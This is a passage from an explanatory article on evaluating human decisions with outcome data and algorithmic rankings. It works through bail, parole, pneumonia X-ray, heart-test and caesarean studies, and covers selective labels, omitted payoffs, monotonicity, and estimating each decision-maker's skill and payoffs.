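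This method works only if the doctors see similar patients. If Doctor B worked in an area where urinary infections were rare, we could not apply her upper limit of 490 to Doctor A's patients. Ranges that don't overlap show that the patients differ. For example, if one doctor misses an infection in 20 percent of her patients, and a colleague's misses and prescriptions together come to 15 percent, their patients cannot have the same infection rate. But overlapping ranges don't prove that assignment was random, so the analyst also has to check whether the decision-makers' cases have similar recorded characteristics.

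### Learning from lenient judges

In bail decisions, outcomes are known only for released defendants, so the most lenient judges' cases are the most informative. Suppose defendants are randomly assigned to one of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those 90 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 60 of every 100, and 9 of those 60 miss theirs.

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) uses such differences to bound how jailed defendants would have behaved. The lenient judge's figures imply that between 18 and 28 of every 100 defendants would miss court if all went free, depending on how many of the 10 jailed defendants would do so. The strict judge's figures alone give a range of 9 to 49. Because both judges see the same mix of defendants, the range of 18 to 28 applies to the strict judge too. Nine of the defendants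 she released missed court, so between 9 and 19 of the 40 she jailed would have done so, a rate of 22.5 to 47.5 percent. Without the lenient judge, that range would have been 0 to 100 percent. It is still 0 to 100 percent for the 10 defendants the lenient judge jailed, because no judge in the example is more lenient.

To get a single number, an analyst has to guess what an even more lenient judge would have found. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) makes this estimate for New York City, where judges are assigned almost at random. If one judge released everyone, that judge's cases would show the average risk of all defendants. If there is no such judge, the analyst can plot misconduct among released defendants against each judge's release rate and extend the pattern to 100 percent.

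In the example, 15 percent of released defendants miss court when the release rate is 60 percent, and 20 percent do when it is 90 percent. Extending a straight line through these points suggests that 21.7 percent would miss court if everyone were released. By this estimate, 12.7 of the 40 defendants jailed by the strict judge, or 32 percent, would have missed court. Arnold and colleagues estimated average risk separately for white and Black defendants, and used these estimates to attribute two thirds of the gap in release rates to the judges' decisions and the rest to bias in the raw comparison.

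The straight line implies that fewer than 4 of the last 10 defendants would miss court, but this is a guess. If judges are good at spotting the worst risks, the number might be 8, and the average would be 26 percent. A curve that bends upwards after 90 percent fits the two judges as well as the line. Rambachan warns that extrapolation may be sensitive to the assumed shape when no judge is extremely lenient, and his bounds avoid this problem by not extrapolating.

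Drawing the line also assumes that the two judges differ only in leniency. If the more lenient one is better at recognizing risky defendants, fewer of those she releases will miss court, which makes the line too flat and the estimated average too low. Rambachan's bounds allow for any difference in the judges' skill and private information.

Both methods require release to mean the same thing whichever judge orders it. If the strict judge also arranged reminders or supervision, some defendants who kept their court date after she released them would have missed it had the lenient judge released them. The two judges' figures would then measure different outcomes, even if cases were assigned at random.

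Extrapolation can also help to evaluate and build algorithms. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) shows that measuring an algorithm's discrimination requires only four averages that can't be calculated directly because of selective labels. Estimating them is much easier than filling in an outcome for every jailed defendant. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), their later study of the New York data, reports that correcting for the missing outcomes made their predictions of misconduct more accurate and less discriminatory.

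### Proxy outcomes

The bounds on pneumonia treated the number of cases each radiologist missed as known, but Chan and colleagues inferred it from later visits. They counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis and a doctor recorded pneumonia between 12 hours and 10 days after the X-ray. A return diagnosis is a proxy, an event that stands in for the state. It works only if it does not depend on the first decision.

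The radiologist in the earlier example, who reports pneumonia in 100 of 1,000 patients, might be right about 41 of them and miss 10 other cases. After a course of antibiotics, hardly anyone checks whether the patient really had pneumonia, so all 100 diagnoses stay in the patients' final records. If an analyst treats those records as the truth, the radiologist appears to have raised no false alarms and to have found 100 of 110 cases, or 91 percent. A colleague who reported pneumonia in 200 patients, wrongly in 155 of them, and missed 6 cases would score 97 percent. On this measure, a radiologist can look more skilled by diagnosing pneumonia in more patients.

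Using return visits to determine whether each patient had pneumonia leads to the opposite mistake. Antibiotics cure the 41 patients who had pneumonia, so none of them come back, and all 100 diagnoses look like false alarms. Chan and colleagues avoid both mistakes by using return diagnoses only for patients who left without a diagnosis, and relying on the estimated prevalence for those who were diagnosed.

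The proxy still depends on what happens after the patient goes home. The study covers Veterans Health Administration hospitals, and a patient who falls ill again may go elsewhere. If 5 of the radiologist's 10 missed patients did so, then at a prevalence of 5.1 percent her true positive rate would appear to be 90 percent instead of 80, and her d′ about 2.9 instead of 2.4. She would look better than an equally skilled colleague whose patients all returned to the same hospital. The second doctor can also fail to recognize the disease, perhaps because the first report was reassuring. Chan and colleagues repeated the analysis using only veterans who get most of their care from the organization, and then counting only misses that led to a hospital admission. Their main conclusions held. Patients ill enough for admission are less likely to go undiagnosed twice, but the admissions check provides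 little evidence about milder cases.

Some return diagnoses are not mistakes, because the pneumonia developed after the X-ray or was too early to see. Chan and colleagues estimate that this happens to 2.6 percent of patients who had no detectable pneumonia at first. Among 1,000 patients, about 23 would have a return diagnosis that no radiologist could have prevented. True misses range from 2 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 18 at the 90th, so the correction is larger than the number of misses they want to measure.

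The 2.6 percent comes from radiologists who seem to raise no false alarms but still have patients who return with pneumonia. In the model, such radiologists should miss almost nothing, so the remaining cases count as new disease. A strong correlation between skill and payoffs could produce the same pattern, and Chan and colleagues found it hard to estimate that correlation and the 2.6 percent at once. They assume no correlation in their main analysis. Their conclusions change little when they allow one and keep the 2.6 percent.

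If no later event is suitable, an analyst can ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes this approach with patients after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. Expert opinions can fill gaps that no statistical method can, and they don't require random assignment. But if most doctors are too pessimistic about a certain kind of patient, the experts may be too. A doctor who shared their pessimism would then appear to predict well, and an algorithm trained on the experts' answers would learn the same mistake.

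## Comparing decisions with a machine ranking, and what the comparison assumes

An analyst who has outcomes, or a way to handle missing ones, usually starts by comparing the decisions with an algorithm's ranking. She trains a model on part of the data to predict the outcome, then uses it to sort the remaining cases by predicted risk. She then asks what would have happened if the decision-makers had acted on the same number of cases from the top of the list. Ribers and Ullrich use this kind of reordering in one of their simulated rules for prescribing antibiotics. If the number of prescriptions stays the same, every additional infected patient who gets an antibiotic means one fewer uninfected patient who does. Both kinds of error fall together, so the analyst doesn't seem to need to decide how much each one matters, and the result can look like evidence that the doctors judged their patients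 badly.

### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018), the best-known comparison of this kind, studied bail decisions for 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released about 74 percent of the defendants before trial, and 15 percent of those released missed a court date. New York is one of the few states that ask judges to consider only this risk, and not the danger to the public, so the main algorithm predicts missed court dates. It uses the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. Kleinberg and colleagues trained it on 443,751 cases, tested it on another 110,938 and set the rest aside for the final version.

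For the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, the algorithm predicted a 62.6 percent chance of missing court. Judges released almost half of them, and 56.3 percent of those released did miss a court date. The judges may have known these defendants were risky and released them anyway, as a judge with a very high action threshold would.

To find out whether judges misjudged risk, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Defendants come before whichever judge is on duty, so all judges in a courthouse see a similar mix. If judges rank defendants correctly and differ only in their thresholds, a strict judge should jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge would release. The data did not fit this pattern. The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The additional defendants jailed by the second most lenient group,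 compared with the most lenient, could all have come from the riskiest 12 percent, but only a third did.

Overall, the stricter judges had a detention rate 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient group's and 18.7 percent fewer missed court dates. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with a detention rate only 6.3 points higher, or a 32.9 percent reduction with the full 13-point increase.

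This calculation largely avoids the selective labels problem because it only adds detentions to those of the lenient judges. The analyst knows how the defendants they released behaved, and a jailed defendant can't miss court. The calculation would be misleading if the lenient judges were unusually good at picking out the worst defendants, because it would then assume a starting point that the strict judges could not have reached themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues present evidence that the lenient judges were not unusually good at this.

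Reordering all the decisions is more ambitious because it also means releasing people whom the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues used the behavior of released defendants with similar recorded characteristics to estimate how these people would have behaved. On that basis, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by 24.7 percent while releasing as many people as the judges did. For every 1,000 defendants, about 84 would miss court instead of 112. Alternatively, it could jail about 42 percent fewer people, or about 153 instead of 264 per 1,000, with no more missed court dates.

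Kleinberg and colleagues report qualitatively similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about information that judges see but the data lack. They also found smaller gains in national data on 151,461 felony defendants, with either 18.8 percent less crime (which here includes new arrests) or 24.5 percent fewer people in jail. Most of the New York gain doesn't depend on sophisticated machine learning, since logistic regression, a much older method, also beat the judges, and the newer algorithm's gain was 25 percent larger than logistic regression's.

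### Goals that the prediction leaves out

Fewer missed court dates are an improvement only if nothing else that matters gets worse. Decision-makers may have goals that the algorithm's target outcome leaves out, called omitted payoffs. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because the law gives judges a narrow task. In sentencing, by contrast, judges consider deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the risk of reoffending, which an algorithm can predict. A judge who gives a long sentence to a low-risk offender for a terrible crime may have predicted that risk correctly.

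Kleinberg and colleagues checked two goals that bail judges might have besides preventing missed court dates. One is racial equity, which an algorithm can harm even without using race, because other characteristics correlate with race. They found that reordering defendants could reduce missed court dates, detention, and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The other goal is preventing violent crime. They found that ranking defendants only by their risk of missing court would also reduce every category of crime, including violent crime. An algorithm trained to predict murder, rape and robbery could reduce these crimes by 57.3 percent without increasing detention.

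These checks cover only goals that the court data can measure. Imagine a judge with 1,000 cases who knows each defendant's exact risk, as does the algorithm. She considers it much worse to jail the parent of a young child than to jail anyone else, and measures the harm in missed court dates:

| Group | Defendants | Chance of missing court | Harm of jailing one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk defendants | 600 | 5 percent | 0.20 |
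| Higher-risk defendants without young children | 200 | 25 percent | 0.20 |
| Higher-risk parents of young children | 200 | 40 percent | 0.50 |

She jails a defendant when the risk is greater than the harm, so she jails the 200 people with a 25 percent risk and releases everyone else. Of those she releases, 30 + 80 = 110 miss court. An algorithm limited to jailing 200 people would jail the parents instead, and only 30 + 50 = 80 people would miss court. That is a 27 percent reduction, slightly more than in the bail study, even though the judge made no prediction mistakes. By her standards, the algorithm's decisions are worse, with a total harm of 80 + (200 × 0.50) = 180, compared with 110 + (200 × 0.20) = 150 for her own.

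Comparing her with a lenient judge would not reveal the reason. Suppose another judge also wants to protect parents but considers all detention so harmful that he releases everyone. Her 200 additional detentions would all come from the middle of the risk distribution, and none would be among the riskiest 200 defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues interpret this kind of pattern as misranking.

Omitted payoffs are unlikely to explain the whole gap in New York. If they did, judges would have to be pursuing some goal that the law doesn't mention, that the checks on race and violent crime don't capture, and that leads them to release half of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants. But such goals could well explain part of the gap, and the comparison doesn't show how much.

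The problem is more serious for parole. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* estimates that a parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing total or violent felony arrests, while eliminating racial disparities in release. The study checks its predictions for prisoners who were denied parole against the outcomes of those later released when their sentences expired. This helps with the missing outcomes, but not with omitted payoffs. A board that denies parole to a low-risk prisoner because the crime was serious is pursuing a goal that arrest rates don't measure.

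### Too many heart tests and too few

Emergency doctors decide which patients to test for a heart attack. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied stress tests and cardiac catheterization, two tests that can reveal blocked coronary arteries. Both are expensive and carry some risk, and they are useful mainly if they lead to a treatment that restores blood flow, such as a stent. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the records of tested patients at a large hospital to train an algorithm that predicts whether a test would lead to such treatment. They compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions about whom to test.

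The test results alone were enough to look for over-testing. Doctors tested many patients whose predicted risk was very low, and these tests seldom led to treatment. The doctors may have noticed something about these patients that was missing from the data, but if so, it rarely made the test worthwhile.

Under-testing is harder to demonstrate because untested patients have no test result. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to these patients later. Many of those with a high predicted risk had serious heart problems, and some died. This is an imperfect proxy for a test result. Ribers and Ullrich point out that using it means counting patients as recovered if they do not return to the hospital. Doctors might also have had good reasons not to test some of these patients, for example because they were too frail for treatment.

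For stronger evidence, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived during emergency shifts with high and low testing rates. Patients did not know which kind of shift they would get. Among patients with a high predicted risk, those who arrived during high-testing shifts were less likely to die, although on average patients on those shifts did not have clearly better health afterwards. An analyst who looked only at the average might therefore conclude that additional tests are useless.

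A single action threshold can't explain why doctors test low-risk patients and also fail to test high-risk ones. If a doctor's threshold is low enough to justify testing a patient with a 1 percent risk, she should also test everyone with a 20 percent risk. Fees or fear of lawsuits might make doctors test too much, and cost pressure might make them test too little, but none of these would easily lead them to test the wrong people. Finding both errors in the same hospital is therefore better evidence of poor prediction than a high or low testing rate. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found signs that doctors used too simple a model of risk and gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

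Payoffs that differ between patients could still explain some of the over-testing. For example, a doctor might test a low-risk patient with chest pain to reassure him. But such payoffs wouldn't explain why high-risk patients did better on shifts when doctors tested more.

### Private information and pooled decision-makers

A decision-maker may also depart from the ranking because she has information that the algorithm lacks. To test whether this was true of the bail judges, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. They then simulated a "predicted judge" by releasing defendants in order of how likely a judge would be to release them. These predictions reflect how judges usually weigh the criminal record, but not what a particular judge saw in court. If judges depart from their usual practice because they have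 noticed something important, the predicted judge should do worse than they do, but it did much better.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the unrecorded influences on judges, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, are a source of noise. More precisely, these influences do more harm than good. Some judges may have useful private information that other judges' errors outweigh. A judge may also depart from her usual practice for an omitted payoff, such as keeping a parent at home. The predicted judge would then look better on missed court dates because it does not account for that reason.

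The bail study also pools the judges. This assumes that they are equally skilled, along with other assumptions that Rambachan lists, including that private information does not vary across judges. The imaginary doctors from earlier show what can go wrong when skill varies. Doctor B and the doctor with a d′ of 0.50 each wrote 390 prescriptions per 1,000 patients, but B's reached 300 infected patients and the other doctor's reached 202. With the same number of prescriptions, a ranking with an area under the curve of 0.725 would reach about 233, more than the second doctor but fewer than B.

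Together, the two doctors treated 502 infected patients, but they would have treated only 466 if they had followed the ranking. An analyst who pooled their decisions would conclude that the algorithm could not improve on them. But if a health authority imposed the ranking only on the weaker doctor, she would treat 31 more infected patients with the same number of prescriptions, whereas Doctor B would treat 67 fewer if she had to follow it.

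A prediction can also help someone who outperforms it. Doctor A reached slightly more infected patients with her 390 prescriptions than the ranking would have, but in the earlier example, combining the prediction with her own information still reduced both kinds of error. Comparing her with the ranking can show whether it could replace her, but not whether it could help her.

### Lung scans and caesarean sections

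Two medical studies that predate the bail study's journal publication tried to explain why doctors differ. Each allowed doctors to differ in one way and assumed that they did not differ in the other.

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016), in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, studied CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery, usually by a blood clot. They used 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients from 2000 to 2009. Doctors ordered a scan in 3.8 percent of these visits, and 6.9 percent of the scans found an embolism. In the model, doctors all rank patients the same way, but each has her own threshold for ordering a scan. Abaluck and colleagues infer each doctor's threshold from how often her scans are positive, given her patients' recorded risk factors. They assume that a negative scan has no value, arguing that it seldom leads to further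 treatment.

The doctors who ordered the most scans had the smallest share of positive results. Under the preferred assumptions about costs and benefits, 84 percent of doctors scanned too many patients. Eliminating this over-testing would halve the number of scans and increase their net benefit by 60 percent. But choosing patients better would increase the net benefit by more than 300 percent, mainly because doctors would find more embolisms. Doctors gave too little weight to some well-known risk factors, and they scanned Black patients less often than others despite their higher risk. So the model allows doctors to rank patients badly, as long as they all do so in the same way.

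If doctors in fact differ in skill, the model can misclassify poor diagnosis as a low threshold. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have an embolism, and both order a scan when the risk is above 5 percent. The first doctor identifies 60 patients with a 20 percent risk each. The second, who is less skilled, identifies 120 patients with a 10 percent risk each. Both doctors find 12 embolisms, and the patients they do not scan have a risk below 1 percent.

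The second doctor can't tell which of the 120 patients she scans are at higher risk, so if she halved her scans, she would miss about 6 of the 12 embolisms she now finds. An analyst who assumes that both doctors rank patients in the same way might tell her to do so, because he would think that her additional 60 scans found nothing and that she scans people with almost no risk. She needs better information, which a machine prediction might provide.

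Currie and MacLeod (2014), in *Diagnosing Expertise*, take the opposite approach to caesarean sections. (The journal version appeared in 2017.) They used data on all deliveries in New Jersey from 1997 to 2006. They first estimated how likely a woman with given medical conditions was to have a caesarean, which gave them an index of how appropriate the operation was for her. Like the predicted judge, this index reflects what doctors usually do. Then they estimated a separate relationship for each doctor:

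probability of a caesarean = F(slope × index + intercept),

where F turns a score into a probability. The intercept is higher if the doctor is readier to operate on any patient, and the slope is steeper if her decisions depend more on the patient's condition. A doctor who can't assess that condition well has to rely more on her general expectations, so her slope should be flatter. Currie and MacLeod therefore interpret the slope as diagnostic skill. The intercept captures surgical skill, fees and anything else that affects all her decisions equally.

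They found that if diagnostic skill rose by one standard deviation, caesareans would fall by 15.5 percent in the lower-risk half of women and rise by 5.5 percent in the higher-risk half. Bad health outcomes would fall by 15.3 percent in the lower-risk half and 9.1 percent in the higher-risk half. This is a strong argument against telling every doctor to operate less, which could harm high-risk women whose doctors are good at diagnosis.

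The assumption of shared preferences still allows some doctors to favor surgery more than others, because the intercept captures that difference. But the slope measures skill only if all doctors give the same weight to the other things that differ between patients, such as what the mother wants, which Currie and MacLeod include in the model.

Suppose two doctors are equally good at diagnosis, and one performs caesareans on 10 of 100 low-risk women and 90 of 100 high-risk women. The other makes the same recommendations, but 20 low-risk women ask for a caesarean against her advice and 20 high-risk women refuse one. She respects their wishes, so she operates on 30 low-risk and 70 high-risk women. In a logistic model, her slope is only about 40 percent of her colleague's, so she would look like a much worse diagnostician, although training her in diagnosis would not change much. Payoffs can also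 make a doctor look more skilled than she is. If she fears lawsuits mainly over high-risk births, she will operate on more of those women, and her slope will be steeper.

Currie and MacLeod cite research that found little evidence that patients' wishes explain the large differences in caesarean rates, and other work that casts doubt on lawsuits as the main cause of unnecessary operations. They also found that women had worse health outcomes when their doctors had flatter slopes. This supports their interpretation, although patients could also have worse outcomes if a doctor follows their wishes against her own medical advice.

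### If people obey the ranking

A simulated reordering assumes that the ranking decides every case. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they are not proposing this for bail, and that judges might not follow an algorithm's recommendations. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, 15 percent of judges followed fewer than 40 percent of a tool's recommendations to release defendants, while 22 percent followed more than 70 percent. Judges who departed from the recommendations often did so because they gave more weight to factors such as criminal history. They may have overestimated the risk, or considered a long record a reason for detention in itself.

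Even when judges respond to predictions, the expected gain may not appear. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that risk scores led judges to give longer sentences to high-scoring defendants and shorter ones to low-scoring defendants, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. They attribute this at least partly to judges' discretion.

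The 24.7 percent in the bail study is thus an estimate of how much New York could reduce missed court dates, with the same number of people in jail, if its judges always followed the ranking. That would be a gain under the analyst's objective. Whether the judges would also consider it a gain depends on their payoffs, which the comparison does not measure.

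## Using random assignment to estimate skill and payoffs

To measure payoffs, an analyst has to separate them from skill. Chan and colleagues did this in a 2022 Quarterly Journal of Economics study of chest X-rays. They needed to know how often each radiologist diagnoses pneumonia and how often she misses it. If all radiologists see the same mix of patients, these two rates can show that some are more skilled than others. They also needed a model to estimate how skilled each radiologist is and which errors she most wants to avoid.

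### Which radiologist reads which X-ray

The data come from 104 Veterans Health Administration stations (local units), each with an emergency department. Chan and colleagues started with about 5.5 million chest X-rays taken between October 1999 and September 2015. They dropped about 600,000 X-rays of patients who had already had one in the previous 30 days, and all X-rays read by radiologists who had read fewer than 100. After some smaller exclusions, they had 4,663,840 X-rays and 3,199 radiologists.

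When an emergency physician orders an X-ray, it usually goes to whichever radiologist is available. Availability depends on the time and place, and the mix of patients may too. For example, patients could be sicker at night. Chan and colleagues therefore adjusted for the hour, day of the week and month, separately for each station.

They then checked whether the assignment was as good as random, using 77 characteristics of the patients and the X-ray orders. If it was, these characteristics should help predict whether a patient gets a diagnosis, but not how often her radiologist diagnoses other patients. The F-statistic, which measures the characteristics' joint predictive power, was 608 for the patient's own diagnosis and 2.3 for the radiologist's tendency to diagnose. The second figure is small but still indicates some sorting. At some stations, for example, certain radiologists read chest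 X-rays only when the regular radiologists are unavailable. Chan and colleagues therefore repeated the main analysis at 44 stations where they found no significant relationship between a patient's age and her radiologist. The F-statistic for the radiologist's tendency fell to 1.4 at these stations, even though they had been selected on age alone.

A case counts as missed if a patient without a diagnosis returns with pneumonia within 10 days. The first diagnosis depends on the treating physician as well as the radiologist. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, an interview study, one clinician described a high-risk patient they would probably have treated for pneumonia even if the X-ray had looked clear. Random assignment gives a station's radiologists similar patients, so if they also work with the same physicians, differences in the results come from the radiologists.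 A radiologist's measured skill therefore includes how well she communicates what she sees.

Radiologists differ greatly in how often they diagnose pneumonia. One at the 10th percentile diagnoses it in 8.9 percent of patients, and one at the 90th percentile in 12.3 percent. These figures and the per-1,000-patient figures below exclude the third of X-rays on which nobody would report pneumonia.

### A test that needs no model

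Suppose Radiologist D diagnoses pneumonia in 80 of 1,000 patients and misses it in 20 others. Radiologist E diagnoses it in 90 of 1,000 similar patients. If they are equally skilled, how many cases could E miss?

Let S be the share of patients with pneumonia. Then

- miss rate = S × (1 − true positive rate)
- diagnosis rate = S × (true positive rate) + (1 − S) × (false positive rate).

Equally skilled radiologists share an ROC curve, and both rates rise along it. Since E diagnoses more patients, her true positive rate must be at least as high as D's, so she can't miss more than 20 cases. Her false positive rate must be at least as high too, so at most all 10 of her additional diagnoses are correct. She therefore misses at least 10. In general, if two radiologists are equally skilled,

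−1 ≤ (difference in miss rates) / (difference in diagnosis rates) ≤ 0.

Suppose instead that E misses 23 cases. The slope is then 3/10, or 0.3, which is outside the range, so she can't be on D's curve, whatever her payoffs are. If 51 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia, D finds 31 of them and raises 49 false alarms, while E finds 28 and raises 62. The exact numbers depend on how common pneumonia is, but E always finds fewer cases and raises more false alarms.

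To estimate the slope for all radiologists, Chan and colleagues calculated how often each patient's radiologist diagnosed pneumonia in other patients. They used this rate to predict the patient's chance of being diagnosed, then estimated how misses changed with that predicted chance. The slope was 0.291, with a standard error of 0.031. Radiologists who diagnose more patients also miss more cases, about 29 for every 100 additional diagnoses. At the 44 stations with better evidence of random assignment, the slope was 0.344, with a standard error of 0.062. Some patients develop pneumonia only after the X-ray, which slightly lowers the upper limit for the recorded slope, to −0.026. Both estimates are well above this limit.

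Chan and colleagues also sorted the patient characteristics into ten groups and estimated the slope with each of the 1,024 combinations of these groups as controls. None of the estimates was close to zero. Among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, one at the 90th percentile of misses overlooked 7 more cases per 1,000 patients than one at the 10th.

For some pairs of radiologists, the diagnosis and miss rates also show who is more skilled, provided that one of them must be better overall. A radiologist who both diagnoses more and misses more than another, as E does, is less skilled. A radiologist who diagnoses more is more skilled if her miss rate is lower by more than her diagnosis rate is higher. If the slope between two radiologists is between −1 and 0, the test doesn't rank them. Chan and colleagues wrote in an early abstract that random assignment identifies both skill and preferences.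 By September 2021, they claimed only partial identification, because a full ranking also requires assumptions about the radiologists' signals.

### What the slope can miss

A slope inside the range doesn't prove equal skill. Suppose E missed 15 cases instead of 23. The slope would be −0.5, and she would pass. But if 51 patients have pneumonia, 39 percent of D's diagnoses are correct (31 of 80), while 50 percent of E's additional ones would be (5 of 10). E would have to be more skilled than D, because D starts with the patients who seem most likely to have pneumonia, and an equally skilled colleague who diagnosed 10 more would be adding patients less likely to have it.

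If 74 patients had pneumonia, the upper limit of Chan and colleagues' range for prevalence, 54 of D's diagnoses, or 68 percent, would be correct. E's additional diagnoses could then come from the same ranking of patients. An analyst who doesn't know the prevalence cannot tell these cases apart.

A single slope for thousands of radiologists can hide large differences in skill. If skilled and unskilled radiologists diagnosed pneumonia equally often on average, the slope might still be negative. The positive slope therefore indicates both that skill varies and that less skilled radiologists tend to diagnose pneumonia more often.

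Equally skilled radiologists may also disagree about individual patients. If two of them make independent errors equally often, they will have the same diagnosis and miss rates even though they diagnose different patients. The test concerns how well they can tell sick patients from healthy ones, not whether they agree on each patient.

### Why random assignment can fail as an instrument

Economists also often use random assignment to decision-makers to estimate the effect of the decision itself. To learn how jail affects later employment, for instance, they compare defendants assigned to strict judges with those assigned to lenient ones. Assignment to a judge is an "instrument", meaning that it affects the outcome only by changing the decision. To estimate the effect of jail, they divide the difference in later employment between the two groups by the difference in their jailing rates.

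This calculation normally relies on monotonicity, the assumption that a judge who jails more people overall would jail everyone whom a more lenient judge would jail. The judges may have different thresholds, but they must rank defendants in the same way. *Rejoinder of "Instrumental Variables" (2014)* traces the problem with this assumption to an example in Imbens and Angrist's original 1994 paper, in which officials with different preferences decide who gets a treatment.

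Radiologist E diagnoses 10 more patients than radiologist D and misses 3 more cases. An analyst who used assignment to D or E as an instrument would conclude that each additional diagnosis causes 0.3 missed cases, but diagnosing a patient can't cause a miss. The calculation fails because D would diagnose at least 3 patients with pneumonia whom E would send home, while E would diagnose at least 13 healthy patients whom D would not. Chan and colleagues' slopes also imply that diagnoses cause misses. With all stations included, the method also suggests that diagnosing and treating pneumonia increases deaths. At the 44 better-balanced stations, the estimated effect on deaths is smaller, has the opposite sign and is not statistically significant, so sorting may explain the result for all stations.

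The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. Researchers typically check whether decision-makers who act more often overall also do so within groups of cases. Chan and colleagues divided patients into eight groups by age, predicted chance of diagnosis, time of arrival and race, and ran two versions of the check on each group. The data passed all 16 checks. E might well diagnose more patients than D among both the young and the old, because most patients in either group are healthy. She diagnoses fewer only among patients who have pneumonia, and nobody can identify those patients from the records in advance. If the state were known for everyone, the slope test would be equivalent to a standard check on patients grouped by state.

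The assumption has weaker versions. *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic (2014)* deals with judges who might decide the same case differently when tired or hungry, and requires a consistent pattern only in the probabilities of their decisions. In 2019, Frandsen and co-authors proposed a condition that allows some reversals, as long as decision-makers who act more often overall also tend to be more likely to act in each case. The positive slope is inconsistent with this condition too, because patients with pneumonia are less likely to be diagnosed by the radiologists who diagnose the most.

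*A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design (2024)* suggests assuming a common ranking only among judges who share observed characteristics, such as race and political party, so that skill can differ between groups. This may not be enough for radiologists, since Chan and colleagues found large differences in skill even among those with similar characteristics. They suggest adjusting for estimated skill instead, and have tried this in simulations.

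*Leniency Designs (2025)*, a guide to these methods, calls monotonicity a strong assumption and cites the X-ray study as one reason. Without monotonicity, according to the guide, comparing two decision-makers gives the weighted effect on people whom only the stricter one would treat, minus the weighted effect on those whom only the more lenient one would treat. Subtracting the second effect can make a helpful treatment look harmful.

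### A model of the radiologist

The slope shows that radiologists differ in skill, but it doesn't measure how much they differ or what their payoffs are. To estimate both, Chan and colleagues represent how ill each patient is with a number drawn from a standard normal distribution. A patient has pneumonia if this number is above a cutoff, k, which they estimate at 1.635, so 5.1 percent of patients have pneumonia.

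The radiologist sees a signal w, also standard normal. Her skill is α, the correlation between w and the patient's illness. The signal reveals the illness exactly when α = 1 and is uninformative when α = 0. Her payoffs are the cost ratio b from earlier, so she diagnoses pneumonia when its probability exceeds 1/(1 + b).

Given the signal, the patient's illness has mean αw and variance 1 − α². The probability that she does not have pneumonia is therefore

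Φ[(k − αw) / √(1 − α²)].

At the cutoff, this probability equals b/(1 + b). Solving for w gives

cutoff = [k − √(1 − α²) × z(b/(1 + b))] / α,

where z is the inverse of Φ, as before. For b = 6.71, the average estimate, b/(1 + b) is 0.870 and z is 1.128. A radiologist with an α of 0.76 then has a cutoff of (1.635 − 0.650 × 1.128)/0.76 = 1.19, and diagnoses the 11.8 percent of patients whose signals are above it.

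The following table applies the formula to three radiologists who have the same payoffs and differ only in skill. Their α values are the 10th percentile, the average and the 90th percentile of Chan and colleagues' estimates.

| Per 1,000 patients | α = 0.76 | α = 0.85 | α = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for the signal | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| Diagnosed | 118 | 110 | 95 |
| Correct diagnoses | 36 | 41 | 46 |
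| False alarms | 82 | 69 | 49 |
| Missed cases | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The least skilled of the three diagnoses the most patients and still misses the most cases. All three have the same action threshold of 13 percent, but poorer information leaves more patients above it. The model therefore produces a positive slope without any differences in payoffs.

If a hospital told the least skilled radiologist to diagnose only 95 patients per 1,000, as her best colleague does, she would raise about 20 fewer false alarms but miss about 3.3 more cases. If one miss is as bad as 6.71 false alarms, the additional misses are as bad as about 22 false alarms, so the instruction would do slightly more harm than good.

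This pattern doesn't hold at every level of skill. A radiologist who learned nothing from X-rays would diagnose nobody, because the average patient's 5.1 percent chance of pneumonia is below her 13 percent threshold. At these payoffs, the formula implies that diagnoses increase with skill until α reaches about 0.72, then decrease. Most radiologists in the study are above that point. *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies*, in which different groups of doctors read the same emergency X-rays, provides some independent support. Less qualified readers suspected pneumonia in the right side of the chest more often than board-certified radiologists did, but there was little difference on the left.

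### From two rates to skill and payoffs

The analyst can estimate a radiologist's skill and payoffs from her diagnosis and miss rates. Suppose she diagnoses pneumonia in 118 of 1,000 patients and misses 15 cases. Since signals have a standard normal distribution, her diagnosis rate implies a cutoff of 1.19. With that cutoff, and with pneumonia in 5.1 percent of patients, only an α of about 0.76 leads to 15 misses. Putting the cutoff and α into the formula gives a b of about 6.7.

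The same argument works with the ROC curve. Each α has its own curve, and these curves meet only at the two corners. A radiologist's true and false positive rates therefore place her on exactly one curve. The slope of that curve at her point gives her payoffs, as it did for Doctors A, B and C.

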